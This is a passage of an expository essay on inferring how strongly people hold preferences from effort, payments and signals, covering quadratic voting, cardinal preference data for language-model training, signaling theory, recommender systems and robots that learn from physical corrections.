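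Biologists use the term "contrafreeloading" for working to get something that is freely available. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that laboratory mice may find the work itself rewarding because they have little else to do. They therefore use seven pokes as a benchmark and count only a willingness to make more as evidence that a mouse wants the liquid. A designer of feedback tools could set a similar benchmark by measuring how often users press a button that changes nothing.

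These prices do not translate directly into strengths. A visit that required 64 pokes took about 64 seconds, against 16 seconds for a visit that required one, so the number of pokes rose 64-fold but the time rose only fourfold. The result also depends on the alternative offered and on the animal's state. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, hens preferred a cage with litter to a wire-floored cage with food until the experimenters let them go hungry.

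An animal can want something without suffering when it lacks it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* finds that mink consistently place a high value on swimming water in demand experiments, but that the scientific literature as a whole is mixed. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, defines a behavioural need by the harm that follows when an animal cannot perform the behaviour, and lists the lack of open water among the hazards of current cages.

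### Votes at a rising price

A mink's effort affects only the mink, but when a household has to agree on one setting for the robot, each member can try to outbid the others. Their bids will match how strongly they care only under a particular kind of pricing. Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Each additional vote costs more than the last, with the second adding $3 and the third adding $5.

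As before, D is the strength of the preference, now in dollars. If q is the chance that one more vote changes the result, that vote is worth q × D. The voter keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than that. Since the cost of v votes is v², the cost of a little more voting rises at a rate of 2v, and the voter stops where

2v = q × D

so v = q × D / 2. If q is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to strength. Suppose q is one in ten. Ada and Cleo each want the robot to take the short route over the carpet, which is worth $40 to each of them. Each buys two votes. Keeping the robot off is worth $120 to Ben, who buys six. He wins by six votes to four, although a show of hands would have gone two to one against him, and $120 is indeed more than the $80 that the others lose.

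No other pricing rule has this property. At a flat price of $5 a vote, Ada and Cleo would buy none, because a vote is worth only $4 to each of them. Ben would buy as many as he could while the odds stayed the same, because each is worth $12 to him. Under the quadratic rule, Ben cares three times as much as Ada and casts three times as many votes, but he pays nine times as much ($36 to her $4). The strength implied by a payment therefore depends on how quickly the cost rises with each additional vote.

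The derivation assumes that everyone has the same chance of changing the result with one more vote. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that this is not quite true even when all voters act rationally. Where opinion leans one way, a person with an extreme view on the other side may gain by buying enough votes to overturn the result alone, which is far more than their share based on strength of preference. But the chance of having such a voter falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, and everyone else buys votes nearly in proportion to how much they care. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions disappears as the number of voters grows. Their proof assumes that voters know their own values, that these values are independent of each other, and that voters act separately.

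The last assumption is easy to break. If Ben buys two votes and gives two friends the money to buy two each, the six votes cost $12 instead of $36. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, consider collusion the system's most serious weakness. They also explain that a nearly indifferent voter who knows that someone else feels strongly would abstain, having no reason to pay for a vote that will not matter.

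Giving every voter the same budget of credits to use instead of money prevents rich voters from buying the result. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of someone who casts four votes for one proposal, three against another and one for a third, which costs 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. The votes show how strongly this person feels about each issue relative to the others, but not how strongly they feel compared with other people. If credits have no other use, someone who cares twice as much about every issue will cast the same votes.

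### Willingness to pay for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum brought willingness to pay into the training of language models. They proved that ordinal comparisons, which record only which answer is better, are not enough to choose the right model. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt. Model A does better on a medical question and Model B does better on a question of style. The developer who cares more about medicine should choose A, and the one who cares more about style should choose B. But their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the developers would still agree on all of them.

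Their alternative is to ask labelers for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Let w be that amount, and let r(y′) and r(y) be the rewards of the better and the worse answer. Training then looks for the reward function that minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

If a labeler would pay $5 and the current gap between the rewards is 3, the squared error is 4. If the gap is 8, the error is 9. The method therefore penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, a single recorded win always fits better with a wider gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method always finds the most preferred model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, the amounts are accurate, and money has a constant value to the labeler. They also derive cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO),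 a version of DPO with the same squared error.

To test this approach, Whitfill and Slocum built a dataset called CardinalPrefs, hiring five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to make more than 25,000 judgments on published chatbot conversations. Naming an amount made each judgment take about 6 to 10 percent longer. Some labelers gave their scores as multiples of a reference improvement instead of in money, and Whitfill and Slocum rescaled everyone's answers to a common spread. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the nuclear family correctly and one was more formal.

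The model trained on amounts predicted judgments held back from training with 55.92 percent lower squared error than the model trained on wins. This is good evidence that the amounts contain a pattern, but weaker evidence that they measure strength, since a model trained on stated amounts should be better at predicting stated amounts whatever those amounts mean. Labelers agreed with each other on only about 67 percent of a small set of shared examples.

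A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO did so 91.7 percent of the time and DPO 33.3 percent. This is probably the strongest result in the paper, because it checks the amounts against a separate judgment by the same person.

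In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact strength of every preference, CDPO achieved 50 percent more reward than DPO. With the real data the gains were smaller:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
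| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as it was designed to be. Overall accuracy was low, given that guessing would get 50 percent, and it depended heavily on how close training kept the model to its starting point. At a looser setting CDPO reached 65 percent and DPO 50 percent, while at a tighter one both fell to 34 percent. CDPO stayed ahead on the weighted measure at all three settings, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

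Nobody paid any of these amounts. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement, and typing 50 took no more effort than typing 5. CardinalPrefs therefore records how strong people say their preferences are, in money, rather than costs they accepted. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal and cite research that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) came closer to a real market by having participants rate AI-written texts and then bid up to $15 from a bonus for their favourite under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules. But the experimenters did not carry out the payments, so the paper treats the bids as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized".

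If every labeler doubled every amount, the rescaling would undo it. Uneven exaggeration would do more damage. If people overstate what they would pay for accuracy and understate what they would pay for a friendly tone, training will give too much weight to accuracy and too little to tone.

### What people say and what they choose

Several studies from 2026 give reason to expect errors of that kind. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Effort predicted the choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6, while the correlation for urgency was close to zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors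 afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, slightly worse than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9 percent). A rule that took its weights from the choices themselves reached 61.3 percent, but it had the advantage of being tested on the same comparisons. Participants also ranked urgency and effort close together, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Lai and colleagues suggest that a deadline is a more respectable reason for wanting help than a wish to avoid hard work, and that stressful emails are easier to remember.

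*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a much larger sample, with 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. The data come from PRISM, a public survey in which people first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and then scored answers from AI models. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 and that of factual accuracy at 88.7. People can rate every quality as important without giving anything up, so ratings like these do little to show which quality matters most.

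Of all the features measured in the text, length had the strongest link with people's scores, although the survey had no question about it. People who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher scores to answers with more of it, when Chen and colleagues measured the quality from the text. They did give higher scores to models that other participants regarded as strong on that quality, so their stated priorities corresponded to how people perceive an answer rather than to features a program can count. But adding personal information of any kind improved predictions of a person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

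Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the written wishes in PRISM, likewise treats brief answers to an open question as "top of mind" preferences, not considered ones. Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that as few as two choices predicted what people wanted as well as a prompt they had written themselves. When asked which method would represent them better, participants often picked the less accurate one.

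Labelers for CardinalPrefs see two actual answers when they name an amount, so the task is more like making a choice than answering a survey about priorities. That is a reason to trust the amounts more than importance ratings. But length can still influence labelers. Chen and colleagues found that people perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, so a labeler may sincerely offer more for an answer that is longer but no better.

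None of these comparisons fully tests stated strength, because participants gave up almost as little when they chose as when they stated how strongly they felt. Lai and colleagues' participants received no drafts, and a PRISM participant could score an answer at 90 as easily as at 60. A proper test would charge labelers the randomly drawn price on a small share of judgments, without telling them in advance which ones, and compare the amounts they name with the amounts named by labelers who never pay.

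## When people know their effort is being read

Labelers have a reason to name an honest amount when they may really have to pay it, but users who know that a system treats effort as a sign of caring have an incentive to put in more effort than the problem needs.

At first, Ben pushes the robot's arm just hard enough to keep the mop off the carpet. Once he learns that the robot treats a harder push as a sign of a stronger preference, he may shove the arm with both hands when one finger would have moved it. Part of this effort moves the arm, and the rest is meant to make the robot give his preference more weight.

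Ben should put the same effort into fixing the problem whether or not the robot records it. Any effort he adds to convince the robot should disappear when he thinks the sensor is off, so an observer could estimate it by comparing those pushes with his pushes when he thinks it is on. In the threshold model, the chance of success p was a fixed property of the robot, but now Ben can raise it by pushing harder.

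### When words are enough

Ben could also just say how much he minds. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to send and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. If Ben lives alone with the robot, he has no reason to exaggerate, because doing so would make the robot waste his time on detours he doesn't want. If he shares it with Ada and Cleo, he may exaggerate to get a little more than his fair share of its attention.

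*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in.

Suppose the right amount of extra care for the carpet is somewhere between 0 and 10 minutes a day, with every value equally likely, and only Ben knows what it is. The robot is programmed to give the right amount, but Ben always wants one minute more. Each side does worse the further the result is from its own target. Truthful reports of the exact number would not last, because Ben would say 6 when the right number was 5, and the robot's programmers would learn to subtract one.

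Two vague statements can still be credible. Ben says "a little" when the right number is below 3 and "a lot" when it is above 3. The robot answers with the average of the range he indicates, which is 1.5 minutes or 6.5 minutes. If the right number is exactly 3, Ben wants 4, which is 2.5 minutes away from either answer. He prefers the smaller answer when the right number is below 3 and the larger one when it is above 3, so he never gains by lying.

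| How much more than the right number Ben wants | Most statements that can survive | Where the ranges divide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number of them | At equal intervals |
| Half a minute | 3 | 1.3 and 4.7 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 3 |
| 2.5 minutes or more | 1 | Nowhere |

When Ben wants more than the right number, the ranges get wider toward the top, because he always exaggerates. So a word like "urgent" is least precise among the people who care most. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that equilibria with such ranges exist, and supplied a correct proof.

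Farrell and Rabin suspect that most sharing of information doesn't rely on costly signals. This is probably true of everyday feedback too. Someone who tells a personal assistant that its jokes are tiresome gains nothing by exaggerating. But users do have a reason to exaggerate when they compete, for example over which complaints will shape the next version of a model they all use.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second kind of message to Crawford and Sobel's model, which carries a penalty for the sender if it is falsified. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Long written complaints may become close to cheap talk too, now that software can produce them without effort from the sender.

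### Spence's model of education

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how a costly action can convey information that words can't. Suppose half of all workers produce 2 units of value and half produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Workers can buy education, which in this example teaches them nothing useful. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y in money, time and effort, but the more productive ones only y/2.

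Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers don't find this worthwhile if y* is above 1, while the more productive ones do if y*/2 is below 1, or y* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, so the employers are right about which workers are more productive.

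This is a separating equilibrium, in which different kinds of people act differently, so their actions show which kind they are. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone acts the same way, so employers can't tell them apart by their actions. For instance, if nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. In a hybrid equilibrium, some people choose between actions at random, so the signal is only partly informative.

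Separation depends on the single-crossing condition, which requires that the people the receiver wants to identify need less reward than others to make any given increase in the signal worthwhile. The name comes from a graph of education against pay. A curve through all the combinations of the two that one worker finds equally good crosses the same kind of curve for a worker of the other type only once.

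Acquiring information this way can leave everyone worse off. With y* at 1.2, the more productive workers earn 2 and spend 0.6 on education, which leaves them 1.4. The less productive workers earn 1. When nobody studied, both groups earned 1.5 and total production was the same.

Signals also matter less to a receiver who has other information. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models a job market in which some employers have direct but imperfect knowledge of workers' abilities. Some of the more productive workers then skip the education that would signal their ability, and better-informed employers hire them. Similarly, a user whose assistant has learned from months of edits that she hates exclamation marks has little reason to complain forcefully about one. Her small effort would suggest that the assistant already knows her preference, rather than that the preference is weak.

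### Ten minutes to Ben, four to Ada

Workers in Spence's model get the same reward but face different costs, whereas people giving feedback may face the same cost but differ in what they gain. Suppose Ben would spend up to 10 minutes to have the robot do as he asks, Ada would spend up to 4, and the robot obeys anyone who holds down a button for long enough.

- If the robot requires 3 minutes, both of them hold the button, and the effort doesn't tell them apart.
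- If it requires 5 minutes, Ben holds the button and comes out 5 minutes ahead. Ada would lose a minute, so she leaves it alone.
- If it requires 11 minutes, neither of them bothers.

The robot can tell Ada and Ben apart by requiring any time between 4 and 10 minutes. Ben will spend 5 minutes if the robot requires 5 and 9 if it requires 9, although his preference is equally strong in both cases. The shortest time that works depends on how much Ada cares.

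If Ben had paid money, someone else would have received it, but nobody receives the minutes he spends holding the button. This is why economists speak of "burning" effort or money to send a signal. To find out whether the information is worth the loss, suppose that the rest of the household loses 6 minutes each time the robot obeys a request. The table shows everyone's total gain in minutes.

| Whom the robot obeys | Obedience is worth 4 to Ada | Obedience is worth 1 to Ada |
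|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 10 + 4 − 12 = 2 | 10 + 1 − 12 = −1 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |
| Only those who make the effort | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 |

In the first column, the 5-minute button correctly identifies Ben, but the household would do better to ignore both Ben and Ada, and better still to obey both. Even the smallest effort that separates them, just over 4 minutes, would use up the entire gain. In the second column, Ada cares so little that 2 minutes are enough to deter her, and the button is worth the effort. So requiring effort makes sense when the people it deters have very little at stake.

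A robot can also give more attention to people who make more effort. If the effort needed for each additional unit of attention rises the way the price of each additional vote does under quadratic voting, someone who cares three times as much will make nine times the effort and get three times the attention. If every unit took the same effort, people who found the first minute worthwhile would continue until they were exhausted, so effort would mostly reflect stamina.

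Under all of these rules, the robot sorts people by the ratio of what they gain to how hard they find the effort. If Ada found holding a button two and a half times as easy as Ben does, 5 minutes of it would feel like 2 to her, and she would do it for a gain of 4. Queues and protests have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Whether honest signals have to be costly

Biologists have argued for half a century about whether a signal has to be wasteful to be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a handicap, and that peahens can rely on it as a sign of quality because only a strong bird could survive with one. He later wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated this Handicap Principle, and most biologists came to accept it.

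Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea. In the model, the same increase in display harms a male in poor condition more than a male in good condition. This keeps the display honest, because exaggerating harms a weak male more than it helps him. A burden that weighed equally on every male and brought each the same benefit would not show which males were strong. Penn and Számadó also repeat Richard Dawkins's objection that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

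Differences in benefit can also keep signals honest. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a full one does, so begging harder may be worthwhile for the hungry chick even if begging tires both equally. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Ada.

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved that an honest signal can cost nothing or even benefit the sender directly. For honesty to be stable, a sender must do worse by slightly exaggerating or understating. This condition restricts how the sender's payoff changes near the honest signal, but not how high the payoff is there. Earlier models made honest signals costly by also assuming that stronger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and incur no cost.

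In the button example, suppose pressing takes no effort, but the household gives 5 minutes off the chores to anyone who does not press. Ben still presses because obedience is worth 10 minutes to him, while Ada still prefers the time off. Ben gives up 5 minutes off by pressing. Spence would have counted this as part of the cost, so some of the disagreement is over what "cost" means. The claim that honest senders must waste something is still wrong, since nobody in this version has to hold down a button.

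*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two views on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer secretly made each sender either "high quality" or "low quality". The sender then chose one of two symbols to send to a receiver, who decided whether to hand over a resource. Senders of either quality earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource, but receivers earned 1,200 only for giving it to high-quality senders or refusing it to low-quality ones.

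The experimenters varied the price of the stronger signal for high-quality players, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. Separately, they varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. The difference was zero in one condition and 1,500 forints for everyone in another, which was more than the resource was worth. In the third, it was 1,500 for low-quality players and 200 for high-quality players, so only high-quality players could profit from the stronger signal.

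| Condition | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sender earns 100 | 59% | 55% |
| Honest sender pays nothing | 57% | 53% |
| Honest sender pays 100 | 60% | 52% |
| Both signals cost the same | 49% | 48% |
| Stronger signal costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% | 52% |
| Stronger signal costs low-quality players 1,500 more, high-quality players 200 more | 71% | 58% |

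The cost to honest senders had no significant effect, but the difference in cost between the two kinds of player had a large one. This is good evidence against the view that cost alone produces honesty. The experiment also suggests that real people may fall short of the theory, which predicted complete separation in the last condition. By the final rounds, only about 65 percent of high-quality players were using the stronger signal, and receivers did only slightly better than chance.

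A designer who hides a complaint form behind four menus therefore doesn't necessarily learn who cares most. The menus help only if people with weak preferences are more likely to give up than people with strong ones. A less wasteful system could give each user five priority flags a month. Using a flag takes no effort, but a flag used on one complaint can't be used on another. Like voting credits, the flags would show what matters most to each user, but not which user cares most.

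### A click that does nothing else

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies the idea of burned effort to recommendation systems. It models each user as having a reflective side ("system 2"), which decides whether to open what the algorithm suggests, and an impulsive side ("system 1"), which decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the time users spend, so it may treat temptation as a preference.

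One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose each suggestion of calm music is worth 10 to her and each suggestion of the singer is worth 8. Once she starts listening, her impulsive side keeps her listening to the singer for 20 minutes on average and to calm music for 10. Other users want the singer, and the algorithm can't at first distinguish her from them. But it has a model of how each kind of user behaves, and it updates its estimate of which kind she is after every choice.

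If she accepts every suggestion, the algorithm keeps playing the singer and she gets 8 each time. If she refuses the singer, her first refusal reveals what kind of user she is, and she gets nothing for that step and 10 for every later one. By refusing, she gives up 8 once and gains 2 on each later step, so she breaks even after four later steps.

Whether she refuses depends on how far ahead she plans. In the model, each step counts γ times as much to her as the one before, where γ is below 1, and her planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Refusing is better when

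10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

This requires γ to be above 0.8, a horizon of more than five steps. In general, the critical horizon is the better item's value divided by the difference between the two values, here 10/2. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than this steer the algorithm, and that all others accept whatever it suggests. The result applies when there are too few users like her to change what the algorithm suggests by default.

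Suppose there is also a small button that does nothing except show the algorithm that she pressed it, and that each click lowers her payoff by 1. She can click when the singer comes up and still listen to the singer slightly less than half the time. That first step gives her about 3 on average (half of 8, minus 1 for the click) instead of nothing. The algorithm then switches to calm music, because her click has identified her and, given her policy, the singer would now keep her for less than 10 minutes on average.

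| Policy | Value of first step | Value of each later step | Critical horizon | Total over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 8 | 8 | None | 800 |
| Refuse the singer | 0 | 10 | 5 steps | 990 |
| Click, and play the singer just under half the time | About 3 | 10 | 3.5 steps | About 993 |

The click shortens the critical horizon from 5 steps to 3.5. Without the button, a user who plans four steps ahead would put up with the singer forever, but with it she will steer the algorithm. In this example the click must cost less than 4, since otherwise she does at least as well by refusing outright.

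By the same formula, a free click would shorten the horizon further, to three steps, so the cost is not what makes the signal credible here. Fans of the singer do not want to click, because clicking would bring them music they like less, and Shirali assumes that nobody clicks on their favourite item. This fits Penn and Számadó's argument better than Zahavi's. A cost might still be useful in practice, for instance to discourage careless clicks, which the model leaves out.

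Shirali's result is a theorem, not an experimental finding. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, keep the same interests throughout a session and stick to a policy. It also assumes that the algorithm has full information about the policies of every kind of user and responds in the way that best serves its objective. The theorem covers only two kinds of item and assumes that people who make music don't adapt to the algorithm. Shirali does cite laboratory and online experiments in which people changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations.

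Even within the model, a click depends on patience as well as strength of preference. Suppose a second user values calm music at 10 and the singer at 5. Her critical horizon with the button is 1.7 steps, so if she plans only 1.5 steps ahead, she never clicks, even though she loses 5 on every song. The first user loses only 2 per song but clicks if she plans four steps ahead. An observer who treated clicks as a measure of strength of preference would wrongly conclude that the first user cares more.

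## What the size of a push tells a robot

A robot arm can measure how hard a person pushes it, so a correction by hand records effort in a way that a click does not. Engineers long treated this force as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common way to make an arm safe to touch, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go, so a person who wants a cup carried lower has to hold the arm down all the way across the table.

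Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, assume that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. Their robot uses each push to update its reward function during the task, so that it carries on correctly after the person lets go. *TATIC* (2026) calls this the modern view of pushes in research on physical contact between people and robots. However, newer robot models that combine vision, language and action rarely receive force as an input. A low-level controller often absorbs the push, and the part of the system that plans the task gets no record of how hard the person pushed.

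### From a push to a weight

Losey and colleagues' reward function scores the robot's behaviour on several features, such as how upright a cup is or how far the arm stays from a laptop. Each feature has a score between 0 and 1, and a weight for how much it matters to the person. The robot knows the features but not the weights. The person's reward at each moment is

θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

The first term multiplies each feature's score (φ) by its weight (θ) and adds the results. The second is the effort penalty, where u is the force of the person's push and λ is how much they dislike pushing. Pushing twice as hard makes the penalty four times as large.

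The model treats the person as a noisy maximizer. The probability of a push is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward the person can expect after that push if the robot then acts optimally. The best push is the most likely one, and the probability of a push falls exponentially as Q decreases. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption about a choice between two options.

Computing Q for every possible push and set of weights would take far too long for an arm that has to react while someone is holding it. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify the calculation by having the robot keep one best guess of the weights and work with whole paths instead of separate movements. When the robot senses a push, it responds in two steps.

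First, it works out the path the person seems to want:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹ × force

The matrix A spreads the push along the path, so the neighbouring points move too while both ends stay where they are, as in a stretched elastic band. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

Second, it compares the two paths feature by feature:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

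Here α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the mop robot's planned path scores 0.2 for distance from the carpet, and Ben's push changes it to one that scores 0.5. If α is 2, the weight on that feature goes up by 0.6. A push twice as hard bends the path twice as far. If the increase in the score also doubles, bringing the score to 0.8, the weight goes up by 1.2.

The effort penalty is missing from this update, although it was part of the model of the person. In the simplified model, the logarithm of the probability of an intended path is roughly

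R(intended) − R(planned) − λ‖intended − planned‖²

where R is a path's total reward for the task. The robot looks for the weights that make this expression large, while a separate term keeps them close to their starting values. The last term in the expression has the same value whatever the weights are, so it can't favour one set of weights over another, and it drops out.

The force of a push therefore affects the robot's weights only through how far it bends the path. Suppose Ben has a sore shoulder that makes every push four times as unpleasant. If he still pushes as hard as usual, he probably cares more than usual, but the robot changes its weights by the same amount.

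### Importance or distance

Whether a bigger push means a stronger preference depends on what Ben gains by pushing further. Suppose each extra centimetre between the mop and the carpet is worth the same amount, w, to him. Moving the arm d centimetres costs him kd², because the force needed to hold a spring grows with the distance and the penalty grows with the square of the force. His net gain is

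wd − kd²

This is largest at d = w/(2k). If Ben cares twice as much, he moves the arm twice as far. The distance he moves it is then a good measure of how much he cares, and a robot that knows k can calculate w exactly.

But people usually want the arm in a particular place. Once the mop is clear of the carpet, Ben gains nothing by moving it further. Suppose he wants it T centimetres from its planned path, and what he loses by falling short grows with the square of the shortfall. He then chooses d to make

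w(T − d)² + kd²

as small as possible, which gives d = wT/(w + k). The size of the push now depends on how far he wants the arm to go as well as on how much he cares. In this example, Ada would like the mop 10 centimetres further over but doesn't mind much, while Ben wants only 6 centimetres and minds a lot:

| Person | Importance (w) | Distance wanted (T) | Movement when k = 1 | Movement when k = 2 |
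|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 10 cm | 5 cm | 3.3 cm |
| Ben | 5 | 6 cm | 5 cm | 4.3 cm |

At k = 1 they move the arm equally far, so a robot that judged by the size of the push would conclude that they care equally. Size is also poor evidence about people who care a great deal, because nobody pushes the arm farther than they want it to go, however strongly they feel. If someone wants the arm to move 10 centimetres and k is 1, raising w from 1 to 9 increases the movement from 5 to 9 centimetres, but raising it from 9 to 99 adds less than 1 centimetre.

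The last column of the table suggests a way to tell Ada and Ben apart. When moving the arm becomes harder, Ada gives up a third of her movement and Ben only a seventh. Rearranging the formula gives

1/d = 1/T + k/(wT)

Two measurements at different values of k are enough to solve this for both unknowns. Ada's movements give 1/d = 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.3 at k = 2. Each unit of k adds 0.1, so 1/d would be 0.1 with no resistance, and she therefore wants to move the arm 10 centimetres. She moves it half that distance at k = 1. A person covers half the distance they want when k equals w, so her w is 1.

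A robot can change k by changing its own stiffness. If K is the stiffness of the spring, holding the arm d centimetres away takes a force of K × d, so the penalty is λK²d² and k equals λK². Making the arm about 41 percent stiffer doubles k. The robot still doesn't know λ, so this method measures how much Ada cares only in units of her own dislike of pushing. It also assumes that she wants the same thing at both stiffnesses and doesn't mistake the extra stiffness for the robot refusing to move.

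Losey and colleagues did not vary stiffness in this way, but they deliberately kept some. If the arm never resisted, people couldn't feel where it was heading, so they couldn't tell whether it needed another correction. They also describe an earlier controller that became less stiff the harder a person pushed, which would make the size of a push even more difficult to interpret.

All these formulas assume that people weigh effort against results when they correct a robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption, which researchers had relied on for years. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, the robot followed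 a script and everyone got the full bonus.

Corrections that took more physical effort were more precise, as the assumption predicts. Everyone expected the same reward for a success, so differences in their effort are poor evidence of differences in what was at stake. Among people supervising a robot that usually failed, effort and precision were less closely related when the arm exaggerated its movements to make its goal obvious than when it took the shortest route.

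### What happens over several pushes

A single push may be a poor measure of importance, but the robot replans after each one and the person can push again. People stop when the path looks right. In the simplest of Losey and colleagues' tasks, the reward function depended only on path length and one other feature, such as distance from a laptop. The weight on length was fixed, so the other weight determined how much extra length the robot would accept to stay away from the laptop.

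This measures strength in units of extra length. The measurement depends mainly on where the person stops correcting. Two people who want the same path should end up with similar weights, even if one gives a single hard shove and the other gives four gentle ones.

Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learns from pushes with a simpler one that bends its path after each push but doesn't change its weights. In a simulation, each robot had to carry coffee around a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot's path improved only near the places where the simulated person had pushed it, so the person had to make more corrections and exert more effort to convey the same preference. Total effort therefore depends partly on how well the robot learns.

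The simulated people in these tests guided the robot back to a desired path whenever it strayed too far, rather than behaving like noisy maximizers. This is closer to the case with a target, where the size of a push depends on both how much the person cares and how far the robot is from the target. The robot still learned well from them, but it learned where they wanted the arm to go, which is easier to infer from a push than how much they cared.

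### Ten people and a cup

Losey and colleagues then tested the method on a real seven-joint arm. Ten people who had never used the robot corrected it in three 15-second tasks. In one task it carried a cup at an angle that would spill the contents, in another it carried the cup too high above a table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control and returned to its original plan after each push.

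With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time touching the arm, and its path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated it on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

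The difference in the last row was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot would sometimes "fall into another mode, and then do things correctly". The participant seems to have discovered that force changes what the robot learns.

The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from pushes, but it could not test whether stronger preferences lead to harder pushes. The researchers chose the desired path for each task, showed it to every participant and asked them to achieve it with as little contact as possible. Participants weren't correcting the robot to suit their own preferences, so there were no differences in preference strength to compare with the force of their pushes.

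### When a push changes too much

It is hard to change only one aspect of how a seven-jointed arm moves. Someone who pulls a cup down toward the table may also tilt it. The update above then changes the weights on both the cup's height and its angle, even though the person had no complaint about the angle. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to push again to undo it.

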